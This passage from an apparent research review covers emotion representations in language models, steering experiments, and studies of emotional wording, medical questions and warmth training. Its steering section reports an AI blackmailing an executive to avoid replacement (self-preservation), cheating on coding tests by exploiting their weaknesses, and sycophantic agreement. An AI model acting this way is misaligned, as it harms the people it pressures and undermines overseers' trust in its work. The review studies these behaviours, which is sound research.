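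This shows that information about the voice is present, but not that either model represents it as frustration. A probe given 18 simple measures of the sound, such as pitch, loudness and duration, also scored 0.67, so the encoder probe may have been detecting a slightly higher and faster voice. When the researchers statistically removed those measures, probes in the middle of the language model still scored 0.66 and 0.59, so they were detecting something beyond those measures. The researchers also took these readings while the models were answering the question about tone, and the readings where the answer begins might be different while a model works on a problem.

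An irritated voice did affect some labels when the words were also frustrated. Among the pairs of recordings that differed most in vocal intensity, the irritated voice raised the rate of "frustrated" labels by 5.4 points with frustrated wording and by 0.2 with neutral wording. The researchers suggest that the voice counts only once the words have raised the possibility of frustration. A simpler explanation is that the model adds up evidence from both and applies the label above some threshold, so a faint signal from the voice matters only when the words have already brought the total close to that threshold.

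### Building an emotion vector

A probe like this needs recordings or messages that researchers have already labelled. Researchers can also start from stories about an emotion and look for the pattern of activity inside the model that the stories have in common. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

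They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, spread over 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a story about desperation had to show it through events and behavior. The researchers then recorded the model's activity as it processed each story, starting at the 50th token (a token is a word or piece of a word), by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* is

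*v_e* = *ā_e* − *ā*

where *ā_e* is the average activity over the stories about that emotion and *ā* is the average across all the emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories.

Some of what remained in the vectors had nothing to do with emotion. The researchers therefore recorded the model's activity on deliberately unemotional dialogues and found the directions in which it varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed those directions from every vector.

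The same vector can serve for reading and for steering:

reading = (*h* · *v_e*) / |*v_e*|

steered activity: *h*′ = *h* + *s* *N* *v_e* / |*v_e*|

Here |*v_e*| is the vector's length, *N* is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and *s* is the steering strength. A strength of 0.1 therefore adds a vector one-tenth as large as the typical activity.

In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, desperate stories average (4, 1) and calm ones average (0, 3). The overall average is (2, 2), so the desperate vector is (4, 1) − (2, 2) = (2, −1). For a message with activity (3, 1), the reading is (3 × 2 − 1 × 1) / √5, or about 2.2. Steering at strength 0.1, with *N* = 10, moves the activity to about (3.9, 0.6) and raises the reading to about 3.2.

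The vectors could still have been picking up emotional vocabulary, so the researchers used a message in which a user says they took Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" reading just before the reply rises and the "calm" reading falls.

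This is good evidence that the vectors respond to meaning, but they don't simply measure the user's mood. In another version of the test, the user feels "really great" after taking the drug and asks for more. The situation is frightening even though the user isn't terrified, and the "terrified" reading is higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, even while the model is still processing the user's message.

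### Whose emotion, and when

Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the vectors mark the emotion most relevant, at each point in the text, to what comes next. They do not persistently store the emotional state of the user, Claude or anyone else. If a message mentions an anxious sister and a calm friend, and later refers to the friend as "her", the reading for calm rises again at that word. The model can draw on earlier text, so it doesn't have to keep every person's mood active.

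The researchers looked for a lasting record by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character had a particular emotion but might hide it or talk about something else. It chose among 15 emotions and was right 39–83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, which shows why a high score on held-out examples isn't enough to validate a probe. A lasting record might still exist in a form that these methods miss.

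A reading therefore depends on where the researcher takes it. The team wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a complaint that Claude's last answer was useless. Readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with readings just before the reply (0.11), partly because the team chose such prompts. The later readings correlated more strongly with the emotional tone of the reply (0.87) than the earlier ones did (0.59). The "loving" reading rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user felt, so someone who measured only at that point might mistake it for the user's emotion.

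Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. The researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then built vectors for each party's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns. The vectors for the speaker's emotion were similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the speaker vectors and the other-party vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern, so these representations seem to be general rather than specific to users.

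The other-speaker vectors are the closest match to what this report calls inferred emotion. The team gave Claude only the greeting "Hi, Claude." and steered its reply with different vectors. Claude wrote as if it were afraid and asked for help when steered with the ordinary fear vector, but wrote "You're safe" when steered with the vector for a frightened other speaker. With the other-speaker vector for anger, it apologized to a user who had shown no anger.

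Here the researchers changed the model's internal state and held the message constant, as a test of this link requires. But the vector may lead Claude to apologize by making it treat the user as angry, or it may already contain part of the apology. The second reading is plausible because the vector for an angry other speaker was most similar to the vectors for the speaker's own "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". The examples are also single replies, some of them incoherent. They suggest that inferred emotion affects response strategy, but they can't show whether accuracy changed, because the message was a greeting and has no correct answer.

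The same comparison showed a pattern somewhat like de-escalation. When the other speaker's emotion was intense, the most similar vectors for the present speaker tended to represent less intense emotions, and vice versa (a correlation of −0.47). This pattern is among vectors, not in actual replies, and it may partly reflect how Claude wrote the dialogues.

### Steering towards agreement

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude on prompts that test for sycophancy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made replies more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made replies less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made replies harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

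In one prompt, a user believes their paintings predict disasters and is scared to paint. Without steering, Claude politely asks how many paintings did not come true and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it calls the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love" and suggests painting happier things. With "loving" subtracted at the same strength, it rejects the belief more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swears at the user and orders them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

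The first steered reply is sycophantic in the narrow sense, since it supports a false belief. It is also kind, so a judge of warmth alone might prefer it. But these experiments used the ordinary story vectors, which during Claude's turn mostly represent the emotion of Claude's own reply. The results are evidence that making Claude more loving can also make it agree more, but they don't show that it agrees more because it has inferred that the user is frightened.

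Steering had larger effects when Claude acted as an agent in a simulated environment. In one scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 handled a company's email and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, while steering toward "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero.

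The coding tests are closer to the student's problem. Claude had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It could admit this or cheat by exploiting a weakness in the tests. As the researchers raised the "desperate" strength from −0.1 to +0.1, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change in "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. In the example they examined closely, the desperate version cheated without showing any emotion in its text, so a reader judging by tone would have missed the change.

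Steering shows that the "desperate" vector can change Claude's behavior, but not that a desperate student could make Claude cheat on the homework. Researchers add the vector artificially and choose its strength, so steering doesn't measure how strongly a student's message would activate it, or whether it would still be active when Claude wrote the code. Such an effect is possible, because the vector also becomes active when Claude processes a desperate email from somebody else.

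A probe has the opposite limitation. It may detect the student's distress in the model's activity even if the model doesn't use that information. Positive results from both a probe and steering still wouldn't show that distress caused the bad answer. A probe could find distress in a message, and steering along the same direction could spoil an answer, even if this student got a bad answer because of a distracting number in the message. A stronger test would start with a calm and a distressed version of the same message that get different answers. It would remove the emotion's direction while the model processes the distressed version, then check whether the model gives the calm version's answer. It would also repeat this with other directions, making a change of the same size each time, in case any disturbance had that effect.

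### Other models and the meaning of "strength"

Other models have emotion directions too. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B name the emotion in Reddit comments, then trained probes to tell pairs of emotions apart. In Gemma, the probes averaged over 90% accuracy at every layer, although the model named the right emotion only about 19% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because each probe chose between two emotions while the model chose from 28 labels, and the probes saw only comments that the model had classified correctly. The gap therefore doesn't show that Gemma represents much more about emotion than its answers show.

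The arrangement of the emotions roughly matched human ratings of how pleasant and how intense they are, and the same pattern appeared in a much larger model, LLaMA-3-70B. The arrangement was slightly curved, so a straight-line probe approximates it well but may miss some of the structure. Choi and Weber also describe a parallel study by Sun and colleagues, who changed refusal and sycophancy by steering along the axes of pleasantness and intensity. That result makes it less likely that the link to sycophancy is specific to Claude.

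Steering works even in very small models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) tested nine models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. A separate emotion classifier confirmed the intended change in the text in 37 of 40 cases. These tests measured the emotion in the models' own text, so they don't show that small models track a user's mood or answer less accurately because of it.

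Jeong also reports that the small models lacked the opposing emotion directions found in Claude. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity between "happy" and "sad" was not below zero in any of the small models. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organize emotions by pleasantness, though the geometry of their activity may also contribute.

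The formula could be responsible for some of this. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, not the average across emotions:

*v_e* = *ā_e* − *ā_neutral*

When vectors are measured from neutral text, each one keeps whatever all emotional stories share, which makes them more similar. In the invented example, suppose neutral text averages (0, 0). The desperate and calm vectors become (4, 1) and (0, 3), with a similarity of about 0.24. They were exact opposites under the Claude formula, which measures vectors from their own average. Such vectors always add up to zero, so they can't all point in similar directions. Until someone uses the same baseline for small and large models, the missing opposites are weak evidence that the models differ.

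Steering strengths are even harder to compare. At a strength of 0.05, Claude wrote coherent blackmail emails. At the same nominal strength, the base version of Llama-3.2 produced text with 125 times the perplexity, a standard measure of unpredictability, that it had at 0.005. Qwen2.5 began writing in Chinese, while GPT-2 stayed readable. Jeong added the vector at every layer, so a given strength could change the model much more in total than it would in an experiment that steers only some layers.

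The change in a model's emotion reading is no better for comparing models. Steering towards "happy" at similar strengths raised the reading by 16 in the base version of Llama-3.2 and by 7,591 in the base version of Gemma-3. Jeong attributes much of this difference to the geometry of Gemma-3's activity, which points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. In the chat version, the activity for unrelated neutral sentences had an average similarity of 0.988. Dividing each model's change by the room its activity has left to vary made the mismatch worse.

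A fairer comparison would match models by how steering affects their text. In GPT-2, the external classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041 as the strength of "calm" rose from 0.01 to 0.02. Researchers could find the strength that produces a similar shift in each model, check that the model still writes fluently at that strength, and then compare how much accuracy each model loses.

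## Emotional wording with the task held constant

Steering changes a model's internal activity directly, but users can only change their words. Researchers have therefore also tested whether emotional wording makes a model answer the same question less accurately. Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree. Dokme and colleagues found that emotional wording lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, while Zhao and colleagues found that it usually made little difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams built their matched pairs of emotional and neutral prompts.

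### Two ways to build a matched pair

Suppose the student with the broken loop calmly asks, "Why does my loop stop at 9 instead of 10?" A researcher can make this question emotional by adding "I feel like crying" before or after it, or by rewriting it entirely as "Why does this miserable loop crawl up to 9 and then die before it reaches 10?"

Adding a sentence leaves the question intact, but the sentence may carry information of its own. "I've been at this for five hours" contains a number, which could mislead a model in an arithmetic problem. If the question asks why somebody left a party early, a model might take "I'm furious about this" as a hint about the people in the story. The sentence may also be so unrelated to the question that a model can easily ignore it.

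Rewriting a problem in emotional language is closer to how many upset people write, but it can change the problem. In one of Dokme and colleagues' problems, a girl has 5 boxes of 50 marbles and gets 20 more, so she has 270. A sad rewrite kept every number but said the boxes were empty, which leaves her with 20 at most. The people who compared the two versions judged them mathematically equivalent, but a judge model caught the error, and the researchers dropped the rewrite.

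Just as a rewrite needs an unemotional paraphrase as a control, an added sentence needs an unemotional sentence in the same place.

Earlier studies mostly looked at whether tone could improve answers. EmotionPrompt (2023), for example, added emotional phrases to prompts. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o scored 80.8% when the user was very polite and 84.8% when the user was very rude. That gap is two questions out of 50. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions ten times in each tone. Its average scores for three polite tones were all between 88.5% and 88.7%, while repeated runs in a single tone differed by up to 2.1 points.

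### Emotion written into the problem

Dokme and colleagues built the TEMPER benchmark from 900 problems: 400 from GSM8K, 300 from MultiArith (easier arithmetic problems) and 200 from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). They rewrote each problem six times, once each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, which gave 5,400 pairs of original and rewritten problems.

To write them, the researchers trained a small language model on examples from a larger one, DeepSeek-V3. The training minimized

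*L* = *L*_CE + *λL*_aux

The first term measures how badly the model reproduces the example rewrites. The second measures how far its internal activity is from that of a separate emotion classifier. The weight *λ* controls emotional intensity. At 0.02, a factory makes its 5,000 chocolate bars in "one lonely day". At 400, the factory is gone and only sad phrases remain. The researchers used low settings for the benchmark.

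They trained five versions of this rewriter. For each problem, they discarded rewrites that changed the content and, of the rest, chose the one whose wording differed most from the original. The benchmark is therefore demanding, and its rewrites do not represent what users typically write.

A program checked that the emotional rewrites kept all the numbers and words such as "each" and "twice". Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the problem was still the same, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. These checks found altered content in 0.8–1.4% of the emotional rewrites, and the researchers replaced those rewrites. A separate audit of 2,400 rewrites found an error rate of 0.12%.

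That figure may be too low. In one of the researchers' examples of a failure, the original problem has children standing 8 in a row, with "7 rows each for 5 different Schools", so there are 280 children. The frightened version, in the shortened form they print, has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". On a plain reading, that means 7 rows in all, so the model's answer of 56, which the researchers counted as wrong, is correct.

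The researchers tested eighteen models, asking for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. These are the average scores with direct answers:

| Problems and models | Original | Emotional | Rewritten back to neutral | Plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 12 open models | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| GSM8K, 6 frontier models | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| MultiArith, 12 open models | 86.6% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
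| MultiArith, 6 frontier models | 98.6% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 open models | 82.5% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, 6 frontier models | 96.3% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.9% |

The largest drops were in small models. Llama-3.2-3B lost 10 points on GSM8K and 11 on MultiArith. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the open models' average loss on GSM8K from 5.1 points to 4.2.

GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, lost 1.2 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MultiArith and 0.3 on ARC-Challenge. The researchers say these losses are close to the noise floor, and they give no confidence intervals. For comparison, plain paraphrases moved the eighteen models' scores up or down by an average of 1.4 points. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to its GPT-6 models, so the large falls are mainly evidence about smaller and older models.

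Disgust caused the largest average fall, at 6.4 points, followed by fear (5.2), sadness (4.1), anger (2.6), surprise (2.4) and joy (1.9). Stronger emotion also caused larger falls. When the researchers raised *λ* from 0.02 to 70, the average fall for four small models rose from 2.8 to 17.5 points, counting only rewrites that passed the content checks. At the highest setting, 39% of the rewrites failed those checks, so some that passed may have had subtler faults.

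### Is it the emotion or the rewriting?

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write plain paraphrases, padded with neutral filler to the average length of the emotional versions. Across all eighteen models, the paraphrases had no consistent effect on accuracy, which suggests that neither rewording nor length explains the losses. Length is also an unlikely cause because, of 1,675 failures counted on emotional versions, 286 were on rewrites no longer than the original.

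Some results differ from the overall average. On MultiArith, the frontier models lost as much accuracy on plain paraphrases as on emotional versions. On GSM8K, the four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters lost an average of 2.3 points on plain paraphrases and about 3 on emotional versions, so rewording alone could explain most of the loss on emotional versions. Rewording may lower accuracy because the models saw the original problems in training, as GSM8K has been public since 2021.

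On ARC-Challenge, the same four models lost 1.4 points of accuracy with plain paraphrases and 4.8 with emotional versions, so the emotional wording seems to matter much more there. But this result depends on the rewriter. When the researchers simply asked DeepSeek-V3 for emotional versions and tested them on four models, accuracy fell by about 3 points on GSM8K and did not fall on ARC-Challenge. They think DeepSeek-V3 made the science questions only faintly emotional.

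Emotional math problems are also unusual, and unusual text might be harder to process. To test this, the researchers wrote versions in Shakespearean English, bureaucratic versions full of legal phrasing, and gross versions that mentioned decay and grime in a flat voice, without emotion words. They tried these three styles on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Style | Perplexity (unpredictability) | Accuracy lost |
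|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 | – |
| Bureaucratic | 8.1 | none |
| Archaic | 23.0 | none |
| Emotional | 23.0 | about 3 points |
| Gross, without emotion words | 22.1 | about 3.5 points |

The archaic versions were as unpredictable as the emotional ones but did no harm, so unpredictability doesn't explain the emotional versions' effect. The gross versions did as much harm as the emotional ones, although nobody in them expressed a feeling. A problem about rotting apples, for example, may disgust a reader without indicating that the user is disgusted. This suggests that vivid, unpleasant content distracts the models, which may help explain why disgust was the most harmful emotion.

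### Rewriting back to neutral

The researchers also trained their rewriter to work in reverse, turning emotionally worded problems into neutral ones without seeing the originals. In 6,388 cases, a model had solved the original problem but not the emotional version. After neutralization, the models solved 4,488 of these, or 70%. The neutralizer could not look up lost information, so most of the emotional versions must still have contained the information needed to solve the problem.

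The 70% figure overstates the benefit of neutralization because it covers only cases that had already gone wrong. A model that solves a problem inconsistently may get it right in one wording and wrong in the next, so any further rewording can correct some errors by chance. Average scores avoid this bias. On GSM8K, neutralization recovered 3.9 of the 5.1 points the open models had lost, but only 0.8 of the 2.3 points the frontier models had lost. GPT-5.4 scored 95.8% on both the emotional and the neutralized versions.

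Removing the emotional wording did not restore the frontier models' scores, so emotion was probably not the only problem. The models may have lost points because the emotional versions slightly changed the problems' meaning, and neutralization carries those changes over. Neutralization can also introduce new changes. Checks found altered content in 2–3% of neutralized problems, which the researchers then replaced.

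The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, telling eight models to focus on the math and ignore emotional language. This reduced the loss in two models, made no difference in one and increased the loss in five.

### How the answers go wrong

In the earlier driving problem, Elvis drives 90 miles west and 144 miles east, so he ends up 144 − 90 = 54 miles from home.

Qwen-2.5-3B answered 54 for the original, the neutralized version and a 57-word paraphrase padded with words like "steadily" and "promptly". It answered 234 only for the 56-word disgusted version. The model used every number correctly but added the two distances, 90 and 144, instead of subtracting one from the other, even though the disgusted version still says that Elvis drives west and then "back east".

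To see how common such errors are, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the failures of four small models into types. The types include attention competition, described earlier; "constraint degradation", in which the model loosens or misreads a condition in the problem; and "premature completion", in which it stops before the last step.

| Type of failure | Original | Plain paraphrase | Neutralized | Emotional |
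|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention competition | 4.5% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 30.0% |
| Constraint degradation | 37.7% | 50.3% | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Premature completion | 6.7% | 13.8% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Other | 51.0% | 22.1% | 16.0% | 12.4% |

Only attention competition is clearly more common with emotional wording than with the other rewrites. But the types overlap, and the Elvis error could count as either a lost condition (the change of direction) or distraction. A judge that can see the word "nauseating" may also be more likely to classify an error as distraction, so the 30% is approximate.

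The researchers also compared the models' internal activity across versions of the same problem. For each version, they averaged the last layer's activity over the whole text and measured its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the original. The average distance was 0.04 for plain paraphrases, 0.07 for neutralized versions and between 0.19 and 0.26 for the six emotions. A probe could tell emotional versions from the others almost perfectly.

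Fear and disgust shifted the activity the most and also reduced accuracy the most. Among the other four emotions, though, joy and surprise shifted the activity more than anger and sadness did but reduced accuracy less. Some shift is expected whenever the words change, so the size of the shift alone does little to explain why a model failed. It also doesn't show whether the model attributed the emotion to the user, because the emotion was in the narration.

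### A user's feeling beside an untouched problem

In a Harvard-led study, Zhao and colleagues added a short sentence in the user's voice before each problem and left the problem itself unchanged. GPT-4o wrote most of these sentences and was told to use 5 to 8 words without changing the facts of the question. Some were rude, such as "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

The researchers tested Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks. GSM8K covers math and MedQA covers medicine. BIG-Bench Hard mixes difficult reasoning tasks, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenBookQA tests everyday science and common sense, and SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's motives and reactions.

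Most changes were close to zero, especially in math and medicine. OpenBookQA scores tended to fall slightly, and a few emotions lowered scores on BIG-Bench Hard. Results varied most on SocialIQA, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. This may be because a stated feeling can be relevant to a question about how someone feels, but the study had no neutral sentence for comparison, so any extra sentence might have shifted those answers.

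Stronger emotional wording made little difference to scores on MedQA. The researchers compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Scores declined slightly in some cases and recovered in others.

They also asked four graduate students to write the sentences for 250 MedQA questions, of which 219 could be scored. The students' wording was milder than GPT-4o's, for instance "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma" where GPT-4o had written that the user was "absolutely furious". Qwen3-14B scored about the same with both sets of sentences, but each question counts for almost half a point, so the test could easily have missed a small difference.

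*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) also found small effects. Encouraging sentences changed accuracy by 2.2% when people wrote them and by 0.6% when a model did. Angry sentences written by people changed it by 0.1%.

### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues then tried to use the small effects they had found. Their system, EmotionRL, reads a question and picks which of the six emotional sentences to put in front of it. The aim is to get more right answers, so the system doesn't consider how the user feels.

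To train it, the researchers ran every training question with all six emotions and recorded a reward *r* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They turned the six rewards into target weights:

*w_k* = exp((*r_k* − *r̄*)/*τ*) / Σ_*j* exp((*r_j* − *r̄*)/*τ*)

Here *r̄* is the average reward for the question, and *τ*, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favor the successful emotions. If only fear and anger lead to the right answer, each gets a weight of about 0.29 and the other four get about 0.11 each. If all six succeed or all six fail, every weight is 1/6 and the system learns no preference from that question. A small neural network learns to predict the weights from the question's text, and for a new question the system uses the emotion with the highest predicted weight.

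On the five benchmarks with suitable training data, EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions. The researchers conclude that emotional wording carries a weak signal that depends on the question. But an average is easier to beat than the best single emotion. The study also didn't test a selector trained on six unemotional sentences, which might do just as well because it too could learn which openings suit which questions, so the gain may have nothing to do with emotion.

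### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K, so we can compare the methods on a single model. Zhao and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the whole problem for each emotion. The figures for emotional wording are averages over six emotions, and those from Dokme and colleagues are for direct answers.

| Study | Change to the problem | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | emotional sentence in front | 0.1 points |
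| Zhao and colleagues | whole problem paraphrased for each emotion | 3.6 points |
| Dokme and colleagues | whole problem rewritten emotionally | 3.1 points |
| Dokme and colleagues | whole problem paraphrased without emotion | 2.8 points |

The two studies agree closely when they use the same method. Rewriting the problem lowered this model's accuracy by about 3 points, while adding a sentence barely lowered it. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the problem also made little difference. The fourth row suggests that much of the drop comes from the rewriting, at least for this model on GSM8K.

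The second row needs some caution because Zhao and colleagues do not describe checking that their paraphrases kept the content. The four models in that comparison each scored 6.6 to 7.8 points lower on the surprised paraphrases, a far larger drop than for the other emotions. In the other study, surprise was among the least harmful emotions, so some of the surprised paraphrases may have been faulty.

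What each study can show about a user's mood also depends on where the emotion appears in the prompt. In the rewritten problems, the narrator finds Elvis's trip nauseating, and the user may just be passing on a badly written exercise. Dokme and colleagues leave messages in a user's own voice to future work. Their result and the harm done by gross but unemotional text are therefore more direct evidence that loaded content distracts the model than that the model responds to a mood it has inferred.

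The added sentences do express the user's own feelings. They changed accuracy very little, but that doesn't show whether the models detected those feelings. Real messages often combine the two methods. For example, an angry student may swear about the teacher, the course and the problem in the same sentence that gives the numbers. Neither study used ordinary users' messages or tested models after warmth training.

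### Medical questions

Emotional wording can change many of a chatbot's answers to medical questions even when its overall accuracy barely changes. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, added a sentence expressing urgency and anxiety to each of 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA, which GPT-4.1-mini had to answer without seeing the options. Its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 58.7%, but 13.6% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

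In total, 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong, and accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, so about 7.4% of the answers got worse and 6.2% got better. These changes nearly cancel out in the average, but not for an individual patient. The anxiety may not have caused them, because the researchers ran the model at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so some would have changed anyway. Rewriting the cases in the first person, without adding anxiety, changed even more answers (15.2%).

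In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with patients' messages. They used GPT-4o to make the messages slightly more vivid, adding words like "really", or more hesitant, adding phrases like "I think" and "maybe". Models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Physicians judged the same messages, and none saw two versions of one case.

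The most useful comparison covers only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, about 160 to 200 for each type of decision. In these cases, vivid wording lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on home-care decisions from 78.5% to 67.1%, and hesitant wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on decisions about visits from 96.0% to 86.6%. The physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.7 points, even when the comparison included edits to the patient's gender.

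These are large falls for such small edits, but the edits may have been relevant. A patient who is unsure about a symptom gives weaker evidence than one who is certain, and a physician can notice the difference and still give the same yes-or-no answer. The study also had no plain paraphrases. The closest substitute is the gender edits, which add no emotion. Before the researchers restricted the cases, Qwen2.5-32B lost an average of 10.4 points with those edits and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 15.0, so these two models seem sensitive to edits in general. GPT-4o lost only 3.4 points, so tone could account for more of its fall.

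Neutralizing patients' messages can also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues rewrote 2,697 real patients' questions as standard clinical descriptions. The models then listed fewer possible diagnoses, and a larger share of them were plausible, but the lists left out more of the most likely and most dangerous conditions. The rewriting also removed patients' guesses and irrelevant details, so emotion was only one of several things that changed. Even so, anyone considering neutralization as a fix should check what it removes.

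### Longer conversations

A user who gets angry halfway through a conversation may also send extra messages, which can lower accuracy even if they carry no emotion. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested the effect of adding neutral clarifications that changed neither the task nor the right answer. Average accuracy across eight models, including GPT-5.6, fell by 4.4 points. To isolate the effect of anger, an experiment therefore needs to compare angry conversations with calm ones of the same length.

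In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) had a language model play impatient customers, who became angry when a booking assistant failed or took too long. They checked that the customers still supplied all the necessary information, and limited the assistant to 30 steps per conversation. On travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 92.7% with cooperative customers to 90.7% with impatient ones. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 62.6% to 47.5%, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from 23.6% to 26.7%.

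All the models apologized much more to the impatient customers. The researchers think the apologies used up the limited steps, which gave customers more reason to complain. Consistent with this, the models that apologized most lost more performance. Apologizing would then be a cause of the failures, but the researchers did not test this by preventing the apologies. The angry customers were also complaining about real failures, and an apology is a reasonable reply to such complaints even when the customer is calm.

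Anger often comes with other behavior that makes a customer harder to help. *ECom-Bench* (2025) separates some of these effects by simulating customers who are calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague, in all eight combinations. When the customer was patient and clear, GPT-4o resolved 58.3% of cases with a calm customer and 55.0% with an angry one. Averaged over all the combinations, vagueness lowered the rate most, by 8.3 points, compared with 5.9 for impatience and about 2.5 for anger. The researchers used only 20 tasks, chosen because the customer's personality mattered, so the exact figures are uncertain.

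Emotion can also change the manner of a reply more than its content. In *DischargeSim* (2025), models explained hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients who were anxious, neutral or evasive. Anxious patients got more supportive replies, and small models adjusted more than large ones. Scores for factuality and completeness stayed fairly stable, so the models seem to have given the extra support without leaving out instructions.

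## Training or instructing a chatbot to be warm

The experiments in the last section varied the user's words. Two other teams instead made the model warmer, by training it on warm replies or telling it to be warm, and counted the extra mistakes. They reached conflicting conclusions. In an Oxford study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warmth training lowers accuracy, especially when the user is sad. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues attributed much of the loss to the extra training itself, which they thought would have lowered accuracy whatever the tone of the replies.

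### Five models and their warm versions

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online through ShareGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, code, advice and refusals, to get 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound like a close and caring friend while leaving the facts unchanged, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

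They then trained five models on the warm replies: Llama-3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They scored warmth by how much more likely a reply is to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said". The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

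Each original model and its warm version answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the marking instructions. These were lenient and counted an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so comforting words around a correct fact did not lower the score.

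The warm models still made more mistakes on all four sets:

| Question set | Extra errors of the warm models |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 points |

The simple average is 6.8 points. A regression that adjusts for the model and the question set gives 7.43 points, the figure the researchers use most.

Some of the mistakes are factual errors. When asked for the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the warm GPT-4o answered World War II, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. In other cases, a warm model fails to contradict a myth. In a summary of the study for general readers, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call it fascinating that coughing "can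 sometimes provide relief".

### Adding a sad sentence

The researchers also put a personal remark before each question. They wrote five remarks for each of eight situations, in which the user was happy, sad or angry; felt close to the chatbot, looked up to it or treated it as a subordinate; or had a lot or very little at stake. One of the sad remarks was "Nothing seems to be going right", and one of the deferential ones was "I really value your expertise". Every model got the same remark with the same question.

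To find out whether a remark widened the gap between warm and original models, they fitted regressions of this form:

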